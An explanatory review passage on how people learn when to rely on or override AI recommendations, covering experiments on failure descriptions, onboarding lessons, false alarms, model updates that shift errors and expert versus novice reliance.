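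Workers earned more when the AI failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations. They earned less when the objects had more features to consider. Even a simple pattern took time to learn. One worker, whose AI failed on all small circles, learned to override it for small red circles and then separately for small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 or so rounds.

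Workers' choices also depended on how consistent the AI's errors were. When the AI made errors only within the failure pattern, their choices improved over time, even if the AI was sometimes right within the pattern. When it was wrong 85% of the time within the pattern and 15% of the time elsewhere, the share of workers who chose well stayed close to 50%. The payments may partly explain this, because at 85% accuracy, accepting a recommendation earned only 1 cent on average, so workers lost little by giving up on the AI. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably removed some who had tried and failed to learn the pattern.

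Real models usually make some errors in every condition. A driver has much less to learn from in a pedestrian detector that misses 1% of people by day and 12% at night than in an AI that always fails on small circles.

Seeing errors can also make people use a tool less in general. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the observed rate would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, so bids fell much less than the error rates justified. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so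 their bids may also reflect doubts about their own skill. Whether the errors had occurred on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

### Telling people where the model fails

For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked without an AI and another saw an AI's answers. A third group saw the answers and, on items where the AI tended to fail, a short description of its performance, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of one group of five difficult items and 20% of another group of five.

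Workers who saw descriptions were more accurate than those without an AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. Seeing descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with seeing only the AI's answers.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than workers without an AI, and the descriptions prevented this. In the task of spotting fake reviews, the descriptions didn't help with the ten reviews they covered. Each review was either real or fake, so a worker who reversed the AI's answer on those ten would have been right on seven. Accepting the AI's other answers as well would have brought overall accuracy to 87%, but workers averaged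 less than the AI's own 73%. Cabrera and colleagues think that workers who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. An instruction such as "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than a percentage.

Workers who saw descriptions also seemed to rely on the AI more for items without one, although this difference wasn't significant in the published comparisons. The researchers suggest that confining the failures to known groups made the AI look more dependable elsewhere. The extra reliance helped because the AI was accurate on those items. If drivers reason the same way, a warning about wet nights could make them trust the braking system more in snow, which nobody has tested.

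The workers' ratings of the AI's helpfulness and their trust in it didn't change significantly. A company that surveyed its drivers about trust could therefore miss a change in how they use the system.

### Lessons before use and advice at the moment of use

A developer can teach users a model's weak conditions before they start, instead of showing a warning on each item. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm looked for groups of cases in which people relied on a model when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when they should have relied on it. A language model then described each group. Some participants studied these descriptions before starting, some saw advice on each item about whether to use the model, and some got both.

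In one task, groups of 50 online participants judged whether a blurred street image contained a traffic light. In the other, people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Everyone who worked with a model first saw a summary of its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Help | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 52.8 |
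| Model's answers | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Answers and a lesson before use | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Answers and advice on each item | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Answers, lesson and advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |

The lesson raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9 points. A lesson based on slices found by Domino gave 80.4% accuracy, which wasn't significantly better than no lesson. The traffic-light results for the lesson and for advice on each item are too close to show which is better. On exam questions, the lesson made no difference. Advice on each question appeared to reduce accuracy by about 5 points, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests). The advice also added about six seconds per question.

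Under the reliance rule, a correct lesson might not help with exam questions because participants got 47% of them wrong on their own. The typical participant who learns that the model is wrong on 40% of questions in some subject should still accept its answers. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, so participants may already have had the warning they needed.

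In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of several exam questions, before and after a lesson with the same descriptions of the model's failures. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the model would fail. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. These results for individual exam subjects come from very few questions. The researchers think participants applied some descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. Everyone saw the same questions twice, and there was no group without a lesson, so practice may explain part of the overall improvement.

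People who get advice at the moment of use can also still be swayed by a model's wrong answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. More detailed advice helped somewhat in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment. Participants accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw one overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate recommendations for each type of input. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75%, because the AI was right that often.

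In a review passage, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that only some ways of showing uncertainty in a language model's answers help people rely on it appropriately.

Information about how a system works can make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read a description of how the assistant worked understood it better but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, also found that operators who understood their AI teammates accurately were less vigilant, but these operators made better decisions over time without slowing down. Accurate knowledge may make up for lower vigilance if it covers the failures that occur.

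### How many conditions a lesson can cover

Stringham and colleagues also counted how many conditions users would need to learn. They grouped school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and treated a skill as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of those problems wrong. There was one such skill for GPT-4o and five for GPT-3.5. Warning users about these skills would cover only 11% of GPT-4o's errors and 38% of GPT-3.5's. Teaching more skills would cover more errors, but each added skill would be harder to justify because the model gets more of those problems right.

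It is still uncertain how many conditions people can remember. Of these experiments, Bansal and colleagues' comes closest to testing this directly. It compared one failure pattern with two, but workers had to discover the patterns themselves. In an earlier study by some of Mozannar's team, only half of the participants correctly described the conditions in which a model failed, and those who did made significantly better decisions. About the same share described the conditions correctly in Johnson and colleagues' study of slice-finding tools. These results favour giving people a description over letting them infer one from examples.

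### False alarms

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. In the earlier example, with 100 foggy trips in 10,000, only 32% of the fog sensor's alarms are correct. In a city with fog on one trip in 1,000, fewer than 5% would be correct.

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, an effect called alarm fatigue. A less sensitive alarm can therefore protect more people. Suppose drivers respond to only half of the fog sensor's alarms, so they slow down on about 48 of the 100 foggy trips. At a less sensitive setting, the sensor detects fog on only 80 of those trips but gives just 20 false alarms. If drivers respond to 90% of these alarms because most are correct, they slow down on 72 foggy trips. These response rates are invented, and a company would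 have to measure them before choosing a setting.

People may also learn to ignore accurate warnings about a model's weak conditions if the model is usually right in those conditions. For example, if a detector misses 12% of pedestrians at night, more than it misses by day, and the driver gets a warning for every pedestrian, the detector will have seen the pedestrian in 88% of cases. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on seven of the ten items with a description, so the warning usually came with an actual error. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well people would respond to warnings about less extreme weaknesses. To avoid alert fatigue, Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only failures that are common or have serious consequences.

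### When an update moves the errors

A model update can harm a user who has learned the old version's weak conditions. Suppose an update cuts the address reader's average error from 8% to 5%. On smudged labels the error falls from 36% to 9%, but on clean ones it rises from 1% to 4%. If the clerk keeps relying on the model for clean labels only, her loss rises from €46 to €70 per 100 parcels, although the model is more accurate overall. If she learns about the change and relies on the model for every label, her loss is €50, which is still higher than before the update because the old model made most of its errors on labels she was already reading herself.

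Bansal and colleagues report earlier experiments in which updating to a more accurate model made people's decisions worse in this way. They recommend compatible updates, meaning that the new version should still be right where users learned to trust the old one. They measure compatibility, which an average error rate does not show, as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

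*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how performance drops after an update, then recovers as users learn the new model's behaviour. It argues that recovery may take longer if users don't know what has changed, and that the problem is worst for people who knew the old version well and trusted it. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the old and new error rates for each condition.

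### How far the results apply at work

None of these experiments warned drivers, clinicians or machine operators about a condition in which a model performs poorly and then measured what they did at work. Most participants were online workers doing short tasks for small payments, and some may not have understood the task or taken it seriously. In a pilot study, Stringham and colleagues judged that only two of six online workers had understood the instructions, so they recruited doctoral students and their friends instead.

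Professionals may be more likely than other people to reject a model's correct answers, because they know the job and so have more reason to override the model. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was correct, the tutors answered wrongly 20.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the online participants. When the AI also gave its reasoning in text, the groups didn't differ significantly.

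But expertise doesn't reliably protect people from a model's errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a simulated patient-monitoring exercise with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Participants rated how worried they were about each of ten patients, with or without an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency. Accurate estimates improved their judgements by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means they worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. Highlighting the relevant medical data had little effect on their judgements, even when the data contradicted the AI.

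Without the AI, nurses easily handled some cases that it had trouble with, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases too. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers' article in AI Frontiers, explains that participants didn't reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong. The experiment didn't test whether a warning about the kinds of patient the AI misjudged would have helped, and it included only 12 nurses, too few to show how nurses differ from students.

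General experience with AI may not be enough either. In a question-answering experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants over-relied on AI at rates of 27% to 30% and under-relied on it at rates of 41% to 45%, however often they used AI. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found a clearer difference between novices and skilled users in about 27,000 real chat transcripts. Novices more often had conversations that seemed to end well although the answer did not meet their needs. Skilled users had more failures overall, but their failures were more often visible, and they recovered from some of them. Skilled users also attempted harder tasks, so the transcripts can't show that skill itself caused the difference.

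The delivery company could run its own experiment by giving a card with the wet-road statement to a random half of its drivers and recording how often drivers in each half go too fast to stop within the distance their headlights show. If 60% of drivers without the card drive that fast on a given wet night, the company would need about 390 drivers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. It could also record how often drivers switch the braking system off on dry days, in case the card leads to disuse.
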